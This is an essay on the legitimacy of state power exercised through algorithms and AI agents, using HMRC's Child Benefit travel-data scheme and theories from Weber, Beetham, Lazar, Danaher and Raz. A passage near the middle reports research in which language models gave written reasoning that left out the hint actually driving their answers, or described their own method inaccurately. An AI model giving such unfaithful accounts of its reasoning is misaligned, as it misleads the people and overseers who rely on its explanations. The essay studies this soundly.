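# Legitimacy and political authority when the state uses AI and digital agents

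## What do legitimacy and authority mean when a state acts through machines?

In political philosophy, power over other people is legitimate when it is morally permissible to hold and use it. Political authority is the right to rule, and writers usually take it to include a moral duty on subjects to comply. Philosophers developed both ideas with monarchs, parliaments and officials in mind, but public bodies now also use software to answer citizens, score them, recommend decisions about them and sometimes make those decisions. Whether a state has the right to use power in this way is a separate question from whether the people subject to it believe that it does.

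A British case from 2025 shows how many questions a single decision can raise. That May, a mother living in Belfast took a short holiday in her native Italy. She flew out from Belfast and came home through Dublin, crossing a land border that has no passport checks. A few months later HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, stopped her Child Benefit, a payment to people bringing up children. It had a record of her leaving the country but none of her return. *HMRC crackdown wrongly targets Northern Irish families using Dublin Airport* (The Detail, 2025) calls her Maria. HMRC asked her for a 12-page form, three months of bank statements, letters from her son's school and hospital records. Maria had a full-time job, which HMRC's own payroll records would have shown, but staff told her to send the documents anyway.

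The flag came from a data match. HMRC gave the Home office, the interior ministry, details of Child Benefit claimants, and the Home Office compared them with passenger information from airlines. That information shows who intended to fly, but not whether they cancelled at the last minute or came back by ferry or road. According to *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries between August and October 2025 and suspended payment at the start of each one. By April 2026 it had confirmed 59% of the claims as eligible and 38% as fraudulent or incorrect.

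The decision was wrong in Maria's case, since she had never moved. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands* reports that it was also wrong for Jessica Paine, a lecturer who HMRC believed had left for Mexico on a work trip that never took place. It was right for more than a third of the others. The department struggled to say how often it had erred. Its head told a parliamentary committee in January 2026 that at least 71% of the suspensions were wrong, then revised the figure to about 60% in March, according to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*.

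Fairness is a separate matter, because HMRC stopped people's money first and asked afterwards, whether or not they had emigrated. A parent who had moved abroad received a correct decision through the same procedure that produced Maria's incorrect one.

Another question is whether the office had the right to decide at all. HMRC had legal powers to obtain the data and to suspend payments where it doubted eligibility. In its 2024 pilot, experienced staff first checked payroll records for signs of a job in Britain. At a workshop in May 2025, operations staff, analysts and policy staff dropped that check because the temporary workers who would run the scheme lacked the experience to do it. Internal auditors later concluded that staff had made this decision at too low a level. HMRC also went from using one year of travel history to using five without planning to, and noticed only after the rollout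 had begun.

HMRC ended payments to people who did not reply, so Maria had a prudent reason to fill in the form, but a duty to do so would need some other basis. What she believed about the process is a separate matter. She told The Detail that she felt she was in a "Kafkaesque process", but she might have felt the same about an entirely proper procedure.

### Legitimacy and the belief in it

Philosophers and social scientists use the word "legitimacy" in two ways, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) calls normative and descriptive. In the normative use, a legitimate power is one that meets a standard of justification. Buchanan, in *Political Legitimacy and Democracy*, equates it with being "morally justified in wielding political power". The descriptive use, more clearly called "perceived legitimacy", refers to the belief of those subject to power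 that its holders have it and use it rightfully. Researchers try to measure perceived legitimacy with surveys and experiments, but these cannot establish whether the belief is true.

Authority adds a claim to obedience. A state has de facto authority when it claims the right to rule and people generally comply. It has legitimate authority when it actually holds that right. The philosopher Joseph Raz ties this to whether people act better by following the state's directives than by relying on their own judgement. Philosophers disagree about whether legitimate authority always creates a duty to obey. Some hold that a state may be permitted to issue a command that nobody is morally bound to carry out. If they are right, HMRC could have been within its rights to ask Maria for hospital records while she did no wrong by refusing.

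Legitimacy also differs from justice. John Rawls allowed that institutions can be legitimate and still unjust. Likewise, an office with the right to decide will sometimes decide wrongly and still be legitimate. Rawls thought that just institutions are always legitimate, but Philip Pettit disagrees. For Pettit, a state is just if the order it imposes protects its citizens from domination, and legitimate if it imposes that order in an appropriate way, so a state can be just without being legitimate. On his view, a government could lack the right to run a fraud detector even if the detector never made a mistake.

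The German sociologist Max Weber gave social science its descriptive use of the word "legitimacy". In his sense, a system of rule is legitimate when the people who live under it believe in it. He traced this belief to tradition, when an order has existed for a long time; charisma, when people have faith in their rulers; and legality, when they trust the system's rational, rule-bound character. He thought the belief mattered because it produces steadier conduct than self-interest or habit does. A tax office depends on trust in legality, and a letter about an emigration that never happened damages that trust.

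Beetham (1991), in *The Legitimation of Power*, called Weber's influence on the subject "an almost unqualified disaster". If legitimacy is only the belief in legitimacy, Beetham argued, then rulers can manufacture it by persuasion, and the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell in 1989 because their public relations were poor. He put three conditions in place of Weber's one. Power is legitimate to the extent that

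- it conforms to established rules;
- beliefs that rulers and ruled share can justify those rules;
- the ruled have expressed consent through actions such as voting, swearing allegiance or making an agreement.

Beetham gives little weight to people's motives for such an action. The public act of voting or signing commits them even if they do it purely out of self-interest.

HMRC's scheme does reasonably well on legality, but justifiability is harder to establish. Most people in Britain probably accept that Child Benefit should go to residents, but they probably also expect an office to check its own files before it stops a family's money. Claimants can vote, and they applied for the benefit, but it is a stretch to read either act as consent to the tax authority searching their flight records. Sana Farrukh of Privacy International, a campaign group, told The Detail that the scheme was a case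 of "function creep", in which the state obtains data for one narrow purpose and gradually uses it for others.

Beetham meant his three conditions as tools for social scientists, who judge a power by the standards of the society around it. The conditions are stricter than Weber's test, but they are not a moral theory. Where everyone accepts that noble birth makes a person fit to govern, a hereditary lord can meet all three, and a philosopher can still deny that the lord has any right to rule.

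People can believe that power is rightful when it isn't, or doubt it when it is. Beetham's example is the British electoral system, which in his account was producing parliaments that matched the votes less and less well. People's belief in fair representation had not changed, but the system's legitimacy weakened some time before the public acknowledged it. HMRC's scheme followed a similar course on a smaller scale. The department began suspending payments in August 2025 and saw the need to act only around mid-October, as calls from claimants increased. HMRC pointed out that the number of complaints about Child Benefit as a whole had not risen. It had suspended payments to about 14,000 eligible claimants, but by April 2026 it had paid only £3,200 in compensation, to 51 people. Anyone judging the scheme's rightfulness by complaints would have seen little wrong with it.

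People can also reject a legitimate decision. HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026 with the payroll check restored and a month for claimants to reply before any suspension. Some families will distrust the new version because of the old one, whatever its merits, and a parent who has emigrated may resent a decision that is correct, lawful and fairly made.

Belief in a state's legitimacy still matters morally. Some philosophers defend Weber's test as a moral standard, arguing that a state whose subjects accept its claim to rule can keep the peace with little violence or intimidation. Disbelief can also be well founded. Tommie Shelby, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, observes that oppressed minorities often see their institutions as illegitimate because they rightly see the social order as unjust. So low trust in a public body is a reason to look for a fault in it, though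 there may be none.

Much of the research on where such beliefs come from concerns procedural justice, the fairness of treatment and decision-making as people experience it. It has four elements. Voice is the chance to tell one's side of the story. Neutrality is even-handed decision-making on grounds that people can see. Respect is treatment that honours a person's dignity, and trustworthy motives are signs that officials care about the people their decisions affect. The social psychologist Tom Tyler argued in a 1990 book that people obey the law more because they regard it and its enforcers as legitimate than because they fear punishment. On his account, fair treatment produces that attitude and leads people to accept an authority's decisions voluntarily. Tyler also holds that people can feel they have taken part without controlling the outcome. This helps a judge who has to rule against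 somebody, but it is worrying when the person or program that receives a complaint has no power to change anything. Experienced fairness is therefore no substitute for contestability, the practical possibility of challenging a decision and having it changed.

### What power is for, how it works and who holds it

A moral test has to come from philosophy. *Automatic Authorities* (Lazar 2024) starts by describing power as a relation in which one party can significantly affect another's interests, options, beliefs or desires. Automation makes that power stronger, extends it to more choices and lets a few people affect more people at once.

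Such power can be judged by its results, and HMRC's scheme has a respectable defence on those terms. The department had estimated that between £10 million and £30 million a year was going to claimants who had left the country. It put the gross savings from the first rollout at £60 million. It expected that eligible people caught up in the enquiries would make up less than 1% of recipients and would face a small administrative burden. It thought this was better than asking all claimants, some 6.9 million families, to reconfirm their eligibility periodically.

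Lazar considers a defence of this kind incomplete. He argues that power over others is open to objection whatever its purpose, and that good results may outweigh the objections but do not answer them. Such power threatens individual freedom because it exposes people to interference. It threatens social equality because it runs one way, even when the stronger party behaves well. It also threatens collective self-determination if the people subject to it have not shaped its terms.

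To answer them, power must pass three tests. Substantive justification concerns what the power is used for. Procedural legitimacy concerns how its holders use it: whether they treat like cases alike, allow people to understand the reasons for a decision, follow due process, and can be challenged, reviewed and dismissed. The demand for understandable reasons is close to publicity, the requirement that the reasons for public power be accessible to those subject to it. Proper authority concerns who uses the power. Lazar uses these terms more narrowly than is usual. "Procedural legitimacy" covers only how power is used, and "authority" means being the right person or body within an institution to take a decision, which is less than a right to be obeyed.

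A sceptic could reply that freedom and equality are also results, to be weighed with the money saved and the hours lost on the phone. That reply works fairly well for the question of how power is exercised, but less well for the question of who exercises it, as Lazar's example of contact tracing in the Covid-19 pandemic suggests. Google and Apple built a privacy-protecting protocol into their phones that could not support the manual tracing done by health authorities. They may have struck the right balance between privacy and public health, but it still seems wrong that two companies made that decision for everyone when democracies have public health authorities for that purpose.

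By these standards, the Child Benefit scheme had a sound purpose and a poor procedure. The result on who exercised the power is mixed. The department held it lawfully, but the check that had kept many eligible families out of the enquiries was removed at a workshop. *Governing the Algorithmic City* (Lazar, 2024) argues that algorithmic power can be properly exercised if it meets the same three standards.

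### What the machine does

How strictly these tests apply depends partly on what the software does. HMRC told the National Audit Office that a member of staff, not an automated system, made each decision to open an enquiry, suspend payments or end eligibility. By that account, the travel match only informed officials, by supplying a fact, or what looked like one, for them to act on.

A system that recommends goes further than one that informs, because it singles out a case for particular treatment. The Department for Work and Pensions, which runs most other British benefits, has a machine-learning model for benefit-advance claims. In July 2025 it published an assessment of the model's fairness, which it discussed with the IMA, Britain's monitor of EU citizens' rights (IMA 2026). The magazine Big Issue reports that the department uses such algorithms to detect fraud in claims for universal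 credit, the main working-age benefit, and that the department says a human still makes the final decision. Both informing and recommending count as decision support, since an official formally decides.

Chatbots deal with the public directly. In November 2025 two English police forces, Thames Valley and Hampshire, introduced a chatbot called Bobbi to answer non-emergency questions. A chatbot like this can affect people without making any decisions, because someone who gets a wrong answer about their rights may never make a claim.

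An automated decision system decides a case itself, or a substantial part of it. Child Benefit offers a modest example, still in force in 2026. Parents of 16- to 19-year-olds must confirm each year that the young person will stay in education or training, and if they do not, payments stop automatically. Deciding and acting are close here, since the same step settles the claim and cuts off the money. An agent built on a language model could act in a fuller sense. It might request the travel record, write to the parent, read the reply and restore the payment, choosing each step as it went.

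Lazar suggests judging who holds power by who has effective control. If the people who deploy a system can steer it, they hold the power and the system is their tool. If the system has learned its own rules and runs at a speed and scale beyond their control, it may itself exercise power. By that standard HMRC's data match was a tool. But an official's formal role is weak evidence of how much judgement they exercise. In the week of 20 October 2025 HMRC staff opened 5,240 enquiries, and the department had considered its temporary workers too inexperienced to interpret payroll records. When one of these workers signed off a suspension, a person had made the decision but had not necessarily considered it carefully.

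*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) describes the danger as "governance by no one". It makes the sociological argument that people recognise power as legitimate when it appears reasoned, when it has an identifiable author and when somebody answers for it. Even a correct decision therefore looks arbitrary if nobody can explain it. The article concludes that agencies that automate carelessly undermine the state's right to govern through law. That conclusion also needs a moral premise, because a state can lose either recognition or the right to govern without losing the other. Lazar supplies such a premise by demanding reasons and a real chance to contest a decision. Maria had no working explanation, and nobody who could act on the one she gave. When she objected to sending the documents, the staff she reached said the matter was outside their remit.

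## Must the state be able to explain a machine's decision?

HMRC suspected Maria because it had a record of her leaving the country and none of her coming back, and it could have explained this in one sentence. Decisions based on machine-learning models often cannot be explained so simply. The model derives its rule from past cases instead of having programmers write it, and the rule may weigh hundreds of variables against each other in ways that nobody can put into words. When a public body acts on such a model, both the person affected and the official who signs the letter may be unable to find out why. Several philosophers think this damages the state's right to decide, even when the decision is correct.

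### Danaher's threat of algocracy

*The Threat of Algocracy* (Danaher, 2016) gives the best-known version of the argument, which separates two complaints about government by software. The first is hiddenness, the covert collection and use of people's data, which belongs to the debate about privacy. The second is opacity. A person might consent to every use of their data and still not know how a system reached its result. Danaher thinks opacity is at least as serious as hiddenness, because it bears on the state's authority over that person.

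He uses "algocracy" for any system of government in which algorithms organise the information that officials work from, and so limit what officials and citizens can do. The algorithms need not make the decisions themselves. A tax office fits the description if its software picks targets for audit when an official asks, issues recommendations all day for officials to accept or reject, or sends out summonses without supervision.

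Danaher builds on an older argument by the philosopher David Estlund about epistocracy, rule by those who know best. Suppose that good results make power legitimate, and that some people are better than others at telling which results are good. It seems to follow that those people should rule. Estlund rejects the conclusion, because rulers must be able to justify their procedures in terms that the ruled can understand, and experts may be unable to do so. Danaher puts algorithms in the experts' place:

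1. A legitimate procedure for making public decisions must let people take part in it and understand it.
2. Increasing reliance on algorithmic systems reduces the scope for both.
3. Reliance on such systems therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

In some of Amazon's warehouses, software assigns each new item to whatever shelf has room, so unrelated products sit side by side. The workers know the arrangement is meant to be efficient, but they cannot find anything without the software's directions. Danaher fears that public offices could reach the same condition through small steps, each of which improves results.

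Danaher does not say exactly how much people need to understand, and the limits he sets are far apart. He would think a tax office explained too little if it told the public only that its software identifies likely evaders, because a state that respects its citizens as moral equals must let them examine and criticise the factors behind its decisions. But he also accepts that they do not need every technical detail.

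The claim that algorithms reduce understanding is partly about technology, and it may be too strong. Danaher gives three grounds for it: companies and agencies keep their systems secret, machine-learning models are hard to interpret, and each new program is built on older ones that other teams wrote. Binns, in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, replies that many systems use simpler models such as decision trees, which sort cases by a series of questions that a person can follow. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, add that an agency can disclose much about even the least interpretable model, including the kind of data behind it and how often it errs for different groups. They think that much opacity is deliberate, and that agencies and suppliers defend it as protecting trade secrets or preventing people from gaming the system.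 Sometimes this defense is right, but secrecy also hides bias, inefficiency and poor design from the public. On this view, a government could remove much of the threat by changing what it buys and what it publishes.

Danaher doubts that human review can solve the rest of the problem, because nobody can properly review a result from a model that nobody understands. Where specialists do understand the model, citizens and courts have to take their word for it, which is the situation Estlund objected to. Danaher also considers giving citizens AI assistants to interpret official systems, but expects that people would end up deferring to the assistants. He thinks legitimacy depends on results as well as procedures, so he counts opacity as a serious but not decisive objection to a system, and he does not conclude that states should give up algorithms.

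### Why resemblance is not yet a reason

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* draws on Beckman, Hultin Rosenberg and Jebari when it calls opacity a defect of legitimacy, but they are more exact about what citizens need to understand. They start from the political philosopher Thomas Christiano's idea of public equality. Christiano argues that institutions in a just society advance everyone's interests equally. But people disagree about what this requires, make moral mistakes and misread each other's interests, so they need to be able to see that the state treats them as equals. A person of normal abilities must be able to see this with reasonable effort. This standard allows some secrecy, for instance when a child is on trial.

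On Christiano's view, democratic laws have authority because only democracy treats people as equals in a way that they can see. Offices and courts borrow that authority. They have it mainly to the extent that they carry out what the democratic assembly decided, and citizens can check this only if an office shows how the law led to the decision. Beckman and colleagues therefore set three conditions for the democratic legitimacy of machine learning in public decisions:

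- the decisions serve the ends of the democratic lawmaker;
- they rest on reasons that connect the law with the facts of the case;
- the people subject to them have access to those reasons.

Publicity consists of the demand for reasons and the demand for access. It protects people who have to obey the law, while open government helps them as voters who shape it.

It is hard to meet the demand for reasons with machine learning, even when nothing about the system is secret. The police may fine a driver because her measured speed was above the limit, but not because she drives a sports car and sports-car drivers often speed, even if she was speeding. A risk score for reoffending has the same fault, because it measures how closely the defendant resembles people whom the authorities caught reoffending. If the police catch some kinds of offender more often than others, the score will reproduce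 the difference.

Even if all evidence is statistical in the end, as a critic could argue, some of it depends on what the person did. A court trusts a speed camera because cameras of that type have been accurate before, but the reading would have been lower if this driver had slowed down, whereas the make of her car would have been the same. The objection to resemblance is therefore weaker where a model works from a person's own conduct, and strongest where it makes a forecast. Beckman and colleagues concede that human officials also rely on resemblance when they make forecasts, and compare this to profiling. They think machine learning makes the problem worse because it can use any feature, including ones that no official would think of or could defend.

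The lack of reasons is made worse because people have little access to how the technology works. Nobody can read the numbers stored in a neural network as rules, and researchers have little theory of why some designs work better than others. The technology fails in ways that people do not expect, and its owners keep parts of it secret. Politicians and the press also misunderstand it. The public can at least recognise profiling by a police officer and argue about it.

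Beckman and colleagues are concerned about machines that replace a step for which officials used to give reasons. They do not ask for an explanation of every step. A police officer who matches a driver's face to a licence cannot explain how she did it and is not expected to, so the public loses no explanation if a roadside camera does the matching instead. Even where officials used to give reasons, the requirement they end with is weaker than the one they began with. They accept opaque systems as long as the decision to introduce them is itself public and reasoned, and appeals go to a procedure that is not automated. This is more practical but hard to reconcile with the three conditions, since a person who never appealed would never receive a reason.

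### Whom the state owes an explanation

*Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* (Lazar, 2022) argues that the state owes explanations chiefly to the political community as a whole, and only secondarily to the person affected. On this view, any reasonably competent member of that community must be able to determine whether officials are using their power properly and whether they have the right to use it.

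Lazar's argument starts from equality. Officials have power over everyone else, and the public restores some balance by setting limits and enforcing them. It cannot enforce those limits without knowing whether officials keep to them. Lazar also claims that people who cannot tell whether they are equals are therefore not equals. That is harder to accept, because an official could treat everyone alike in secret, but his argument needs only the point about enforcement.

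The other route starts from authorisation, which Lazar compares to consent. Both work only if the people who give them know what they are agreeing to and can take it back, and others can find out about the agreement. He imagines a town that appoints 1,000 litter constables. A computer picks them at random and notifies them privately, and nobody keeps a record. One of them orders a passer-by to pick up some litter. The appointment is genuine, but neither the passer-by nor anyone else can check it. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the constable authority.

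If the state owes the community a duty to explain its decisions, it must be able to give an explanation when asked, but it need not explain every decision separately. It can often explain a system as a whole. The public needs to know what rules the system applies, what evidence it uses, whether it treats like cases alike and whether a trivial change in the data would reverse a decision. It also needs to know which people were responsible and who authorised them. Much of this information is about the institution, so a government can provide it without explaining the inner workings of a neural network. The state can still meet its duty when a public explanation would help people game a sensitive system, because officials can explain the system in confidence to elected representatives, as they might with military uses of AI.

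This last point exposes a weakness in Lazar's theory. In March 2025 the US State Department announced "Catch and Revoke", a policy under which an AI tool reviews foreign students' social media for signs of support for terrorist groups. Citing reports, Pamuk writes in *Beyond Transparency* that 1,400 visas were revoked in the first month and a half, and that the students were given neither evidence nor grounds. A confidential briefing to Congress might meet much of Lazar's main requirement without telling any student why their visa was revoked. Lazar also says that the state owes explanations to people whose freedom it restricts, but a theory that puts the person affected first handles this case better. Lazar's theory is better at handling faults that no individual would notice, such as a model that is slightly less accurate in one region than in another.

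### One score and three explanations

Suppose a law lets a job office send a claimant on a full-time training course if the claimant is unlikely to find work without it. Those who refuse lose part of their benefit. The office uses a model to estimate each claimant's risk of still being unemployed in a year, and sends everyone above 65% on the course. Anna, a 53-year-old former warehouse clerk, scores 72%. She would rather keep applying for jobs, and she asks why she has to go.

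The office could explain the score statistically by telling Anna that 72% of past claimants with records like hers were still out of work after a year, and that her age, her postcode and the length of her last job did most to raise her score. This may all be true, but it concerns other people, and it doesn't show whether Anna is more like the 72% or the 28% who found work. The score also depends on what the model includes. If it had included her forklift licence, she might have scored 55%, even though her prospects would have been the same.

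A counterfactual explanation would tell Anna what would have changed the result. With a certificate in stock-control software, for example, her score would have been 61% and the office would have left her alone. The office can work this out without examining the inside of the model, and Anna can act on it. But Pamuk points out that Anna learns what to do and not why, so she has to take the advice on trust, and the office gains influence over choices that used to be hers. The certificate may not even help her find a job, since people who hold one may find work sooner because they differ from Anna in other ways. Chomanski (2022), in *Legitimacy and automated decisions*, adds that checking whether a counterfactual is accurate takes technical skill.

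A legal explanation would begin with the statute, which allows the office to require training for people who are unlikely to find work without it. Anna has made 40 applications in four months and had no interviews. Most warehouses in the area now want experience with software she has never used, and the course teaches that software. She can dispute any of these statements, and a tribunal can check them. The score may have prompted an official to open her file, but the decision does not rest on it.

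| Explanation | Does it show that the decision serves the law's purpose? | Does it connect the law with Anna's case? | Does it give Anna access to the reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical | No. The score predicts unemployment, and the law asks whether training would help. | No. It describes people who resemble her. | Partly. She can follow the figure but not check it. |
| Counterfactual | No | Partly. It picks out a fact about her but not why the law makes it matter. | Partly. She can act on it but not question it. |
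| Legal | Only with evidence that the course works | Yes | Yes |

The legal explanation is the best of these, but even it is incomplete without an account of the law's purpose. A model that predicts unemployment perfectly could still send the wrong people on a course, because a claimant with a 95% risk may be beyond the help of any course, while one with a 50% risk may need only a week of it.

A good letter to Anna would not satisfy Lazar either. The public would also need to know who set the threshold at 65%, on what authority, and how often the model is wrong. Pamuk similarly argues that citizens can hold a government to account only if it justifies the system's goals, how well the system meets them, and who gains and loses. Disclosing a model's workings in detail does not do this, because most people need experts to interpret them, and the experts often work for the company that sold the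 system.

### When the stated reason is not the real one

Another weakness of the legal explanation is that an official can write it after the decision is made. If the office sends everyone above 65% on the course whatever their files contain, Anna's letter gives her good reasons that played no part in the decision, yet it looks just like an honest letter.

Human judges' stated reasons are also an unreliable guide to what influences their sentences, according to a research review by Jane Goodman-Delahunty and Siegfried Ludwig Sporer that Chomanski cites. In one study they reviewed, judges setting bail mentioned a complex set of factors, always including the defendant's ties to the community, but in practice they followed the prosecutor's recommendation. Chomanski concludes that critics of algorithms compare real machines with ideal officials.

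Lazar replies that publicity never depended on knowing what officials were thinking. An institution can show what procedure it followed, what evidence it used, what rationale it gave and whether it treated like cases alike. This is a good answer for appeals, because a higher court can reject a judge's stated reasons as bad in law without asking whether they were sincere. It is less satisfactory for the bail judges, whose procedure and rationale would both have seemed acceptable in the written record. Only the comparison of many cases revealed what they were doing, and it gave nobody an explanation when the decisions were made.

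Language models complicate matters because they can write a fluent legal explanation for almost any outcome, and that explanation may leave out something that affected the result. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, reports an experiment in which models answered the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

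Lindsey and colleagues, another group at Anthropic, traced the internal steps of a smaller model in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). To add 36 and 59, the model estimated the rough size of the sum along one path and worked out the last digit along another. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, its answer described carrying the one, the method taught in school. Newer models have replaced those in both studies, and the hints were artificial, so the percentages may not hold for a system a job office would buy today. The findings still show that an office should not treat a model's account of itself as a record of how it reached a decision.

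The office can rerun a model's decision with one fact changed, which nobody can do with a judge's decision at a bail hearing. It can run Anna's file again with a different postcode, or with 60 job applications instead of 40, and see whether the result changes. If the letter cites her applications but their number makes no difference to the result, the letter's explanation is false.

### Whether opacity is the real problem

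Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, thinks Danaher's argument is too simple. On this account, opacity destroys legitimacy only when it leads to violations of rulers' duties to the public or of the public's rights. But an algorithm does not seem to be bound by such duties the way a minister is. The standards that condemn a secretive human government therefore apply with less force to government by algorithm, and anyone who thinks such government is illegitimate needs a different argument.

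Volkov's point matters most for a state in which software governs, but Anna's job office still has a head, a minister and legal duties, whatever tools it uses. If its officials owe her reasons and cannot give them while they rely on the model, they violate that duty by relying on it. One could also draw the opposite lesson from Volkov's premise. If an algorithm cannot owe anybody anything, that looks like a strong reason not to let it rule.

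Chomanski is more troubled by whether citizens can understand the algorithms. He proposes a weaker version of Danaher's principle, on which a lack of understanding and informed participation gives some reason to think a decision less legitimate and puts the burden of justification on the government. Even this weaker version is demanding. He imagines a city that must consult the public before it changes a law, but holds the meeting somewhere people can reach only by helicopter, so hardly anyone can use their right to attend. A right to understand an algorithm is similar if understanding it takes months of study, and the people whom welfare algorithms assess often have the least time and money to spare.

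Most people also have little incentive to learn the details of a policy, because one vote is unlikely to change it. Staying ignorant can be rational, especially about a system that most voters never expect to encounter, such as one that estimates the risk of child abuse. This is probably why participation did not rise when some cities introduced mapping software to involve residents in planning decisions. Chomanski suggests that citizens may have little to lose from algorithms, since they understand so little of how human officials decide, and that results should carry more weight.

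His evidence counts heavily against any theory that requires citizens in general to understand the machinery, but less against a right to reasons in one's own case. Anna doesn't need to understand algorithms to answer a claim that she has never used a piece of software. Lazar's requirement also survives, because he asks only that a competent citizen be able to find out, and people who never read an audit can benefit from one. Hardly any Child Benefit claimant could have discovered how HMRC's scheme lost its payroll check, but the department's auditors could.

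## Does a more accurate machine gain a right to be obeyed?

If Chomanski is right that people understand little of how officials decide, perhaps they should judge public bodies by their results. Suppose a tax office has a digital agent that uses people's records to work out what they owe, and people who follow it pay the right amount more often than people who rely on their own reading of the law. The strongest argument for obeying the agent starts from taxpayers' existing duty to pay what the law requires. When they pay too little, other people make up the difference. Someone who knows she would make fewer mistakes by following the agent, but ignores it because she wants to decide for herself, makes other people cover any tax she underpays as a result. Her wish to decide for herself may deserve respect when she chooses a career, but it is hard to see why it should count for much when she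 files a tax return.

### Raz's service conception

This argument applies the service conception, Joseph Raz's theory of legitimate authority and probably the most influential one in recent philosophy. Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, a 2006 article, asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer is that an authority must serve the people under it by helping them do what they already have reason to do. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out three conditions:

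- The normal justification thesis: people would act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following the authority's directives than by weighing those reasons themselves.
- The independence condition: in the matter at hand, it is more important to act on the right reasons than to decide for oneself.
- The dependence thesis: the authority bases its directives on its own assessment of the reasons that already apply to its subjects.

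On Raz's view, a directive that meets these conditions replaces a person's own reasons, because the authority has already taken them into account. He calls this pre-emption. Suppose Leila, an employee, thinks she can deduct the cost of an evening course, but the agent's figure leaves the deduction out. If the agent were only an adviser, she would weigh its answer alongside her own reasons. With pre-emption, she acts on its answer instead of those reasons. Raz compares this to a court's final judgment, which the parties cannot reopen, as Placani (2021) explains in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. If Leila weighed everything again each time, she would bring back the mistakes that the agent could have helped her avoid. She may still believe that the deduction is allowed, since Raz asks her only to act on the directive.

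The independence condition limits what the agent can require of Leila. The agent may be the best guide to which charitable gifts reduce her tax bill, but that gives it no authority over which charity she supports, even if it could choose a more effective one.

The dependence thesis is harder to apply to software. A program probably does not assess reasons in the sense Raz had in mind, but the tax office does, and as long as its officials can steer the agent, the authority would belong to the office. The thesis also rules out some accurate systems. An agent that settled every doubtful point in the government's favour might still make fewer mistakes than taxpayers do, but its directives would be based partly on the government's wish for money rather than on the reasons that apply to taxpayers.

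### One agent and two groups of taxpayers

Suppose taxpayers who rely on their own judgement get their tax right in 85 cases out of 100. Employees who follow the agent get it right in 96. Self-employed people who follow it get it right in only 80, perhaps because its designers tested it mainly on wages and it handles irregular income badly.

For employees, the agent cuts mistakes from 15 to 4. If it also meets the other two conditions, Leila has a duty under Raz's theory to follow it, even in the four cases where it is wrong, unless she can reliably tell which they are. For self-employed people, the agent raises mistakes from 15 to 20. Owen, a plumber, therefore has no duty to follow it, though he still has to pay the right tax. If the office fines people who depart from the agent's figure, he has a prudential reason to comply, but only the kind Maria had for filling in HMRC's form.

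An average would hide the difference. If 15 in every 100 taxpayers are self-employed and everybody follows the agent, 93.6% of cases are handled correctly. That is well above 85%, so an office that published only the average would seem to have authority over everyone.

Authority of this kind is piecemeal, and it can vary from person to person and from one subject to another. A tax adviser who gets 98% of her own returns right has no duty to adopt the agent's figures. An employee who also rents out a room may have a duty to follow the agent on her wages but not on her rent. Raz accepts this consequence. *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me Doesn't Give You a Right* (Himma, 2007) reports that Raz thinks even reasonably just states claim more authority than they have.

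A tax office can hardly run a separate system for each taxpayer, but it doesn't have to treat all its directives alike. Placani gives the example of a yacht club whose board bans inflatable toys from the marina. A member with no opinion about the toys still has reason to obey, because the club runs better with a board. Similarly, the tax adviser may have good reason to follow the office's rules on deadlines and forms while working out the tax herself. The office could make the agent's figure binding on employees and offer it to self-employed people as advice.

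### Good advice and the right to command

Himma thinks even Leila has no duty to obey. A sensible patient gives her doctor's opinion great weight without surrendering her own judgement, and people with serious illnesses often check what they are told against recent research. If Leila can benefit from the agent's accuracy in this way, she has no reason to stop deciding for herself.

A person who sometimes overrules a more accurate agent can do better than by always obeying it, but only if she picks the right cases. Suppose the agent is right in 96 cases out of 100. She overrules it in four, and her own answer is right whenever the agent's is wrong. If the agent was wrong in three of the four, she ends with 98 correct answers. If it was wrong in only one, she ends with 94 and would have done better to obey. Overruling the agent helps her only if she is right more than half the time when she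 does it. That becomes harder as the agent improves, because there are fewer mistakes left to find. Himma allows that it may be rational to follow an adviser without second-guessing when the gap in competence is very wide or the adviser never errs.

*Against Deference to Authority* uses Raz's reliance on results to challenge his account of pre-emption. It argues that people would probably do better with an automatic habit of obedience that they can break than by excluding their own reasons altogether. With such a habit, Leila would normally pay the agent's figure without thinking, but would stop if it were ten times last year's. A defender of Raz could reply that a directive excludes only some reasons, so it could rule out ordinary disagreement but still let people act on glaring errors. The two views would then differ little in practice.

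Himma's other objection is more damaging, because it would apply even to a perfect agent. He imagines an adviser who is never wrong about morality and always directs people to do what it requires. People ought to do what this adviser directs, but only because morality already requires it. Likewise, if the agent correctly reports that Leila owes £312, she owes it because of the tax law and would owe it even if the agent had never existed.

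Raz's standard reply is that authorities can create new duties by solving coordination problems, such as which side of the road to drive on. Himma answers that a driver on the wrong side does wrong by endangering people, not by disobeying whoever made the rule. Tax offers a better case for Raz, since the law may leave open how much of a plumber's phone bill counts as a business expense. Somebody has to choose a method, and that choice can settle what the plumber owes. But accuracy is a poor basis for the right to choose, because there is no correct answer until the choice is made. The agent might be good at choosing sensible methods, but many people could do that too.

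Good guidance doesn't bring a right to punish either. A child who steals from a neighbour has wronged the neighbour, but punishing the child is normally up to the parents. Himma concludes that punishment requires a special relationship as well as a wrong, and that reliability doesn't create that relationship. Raz's test also sets no limit on how severe a penalty may be, so it would let a reliable authority execute people for parking in front of a fire hydrant.

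Himma compares two imaginary countries. The officials of Coercia make laws that require exactly what people ought to do, but they regard their subjects as an inferior race and never listen to them. The officials of Consentia are no wiser than anyone else, but citizens elect them, can remove them and get a hearing before important decisions. Raz's test seems to support the authority of Coercia's officials, because they know better than their subjects, and gives no support to Consentia's.

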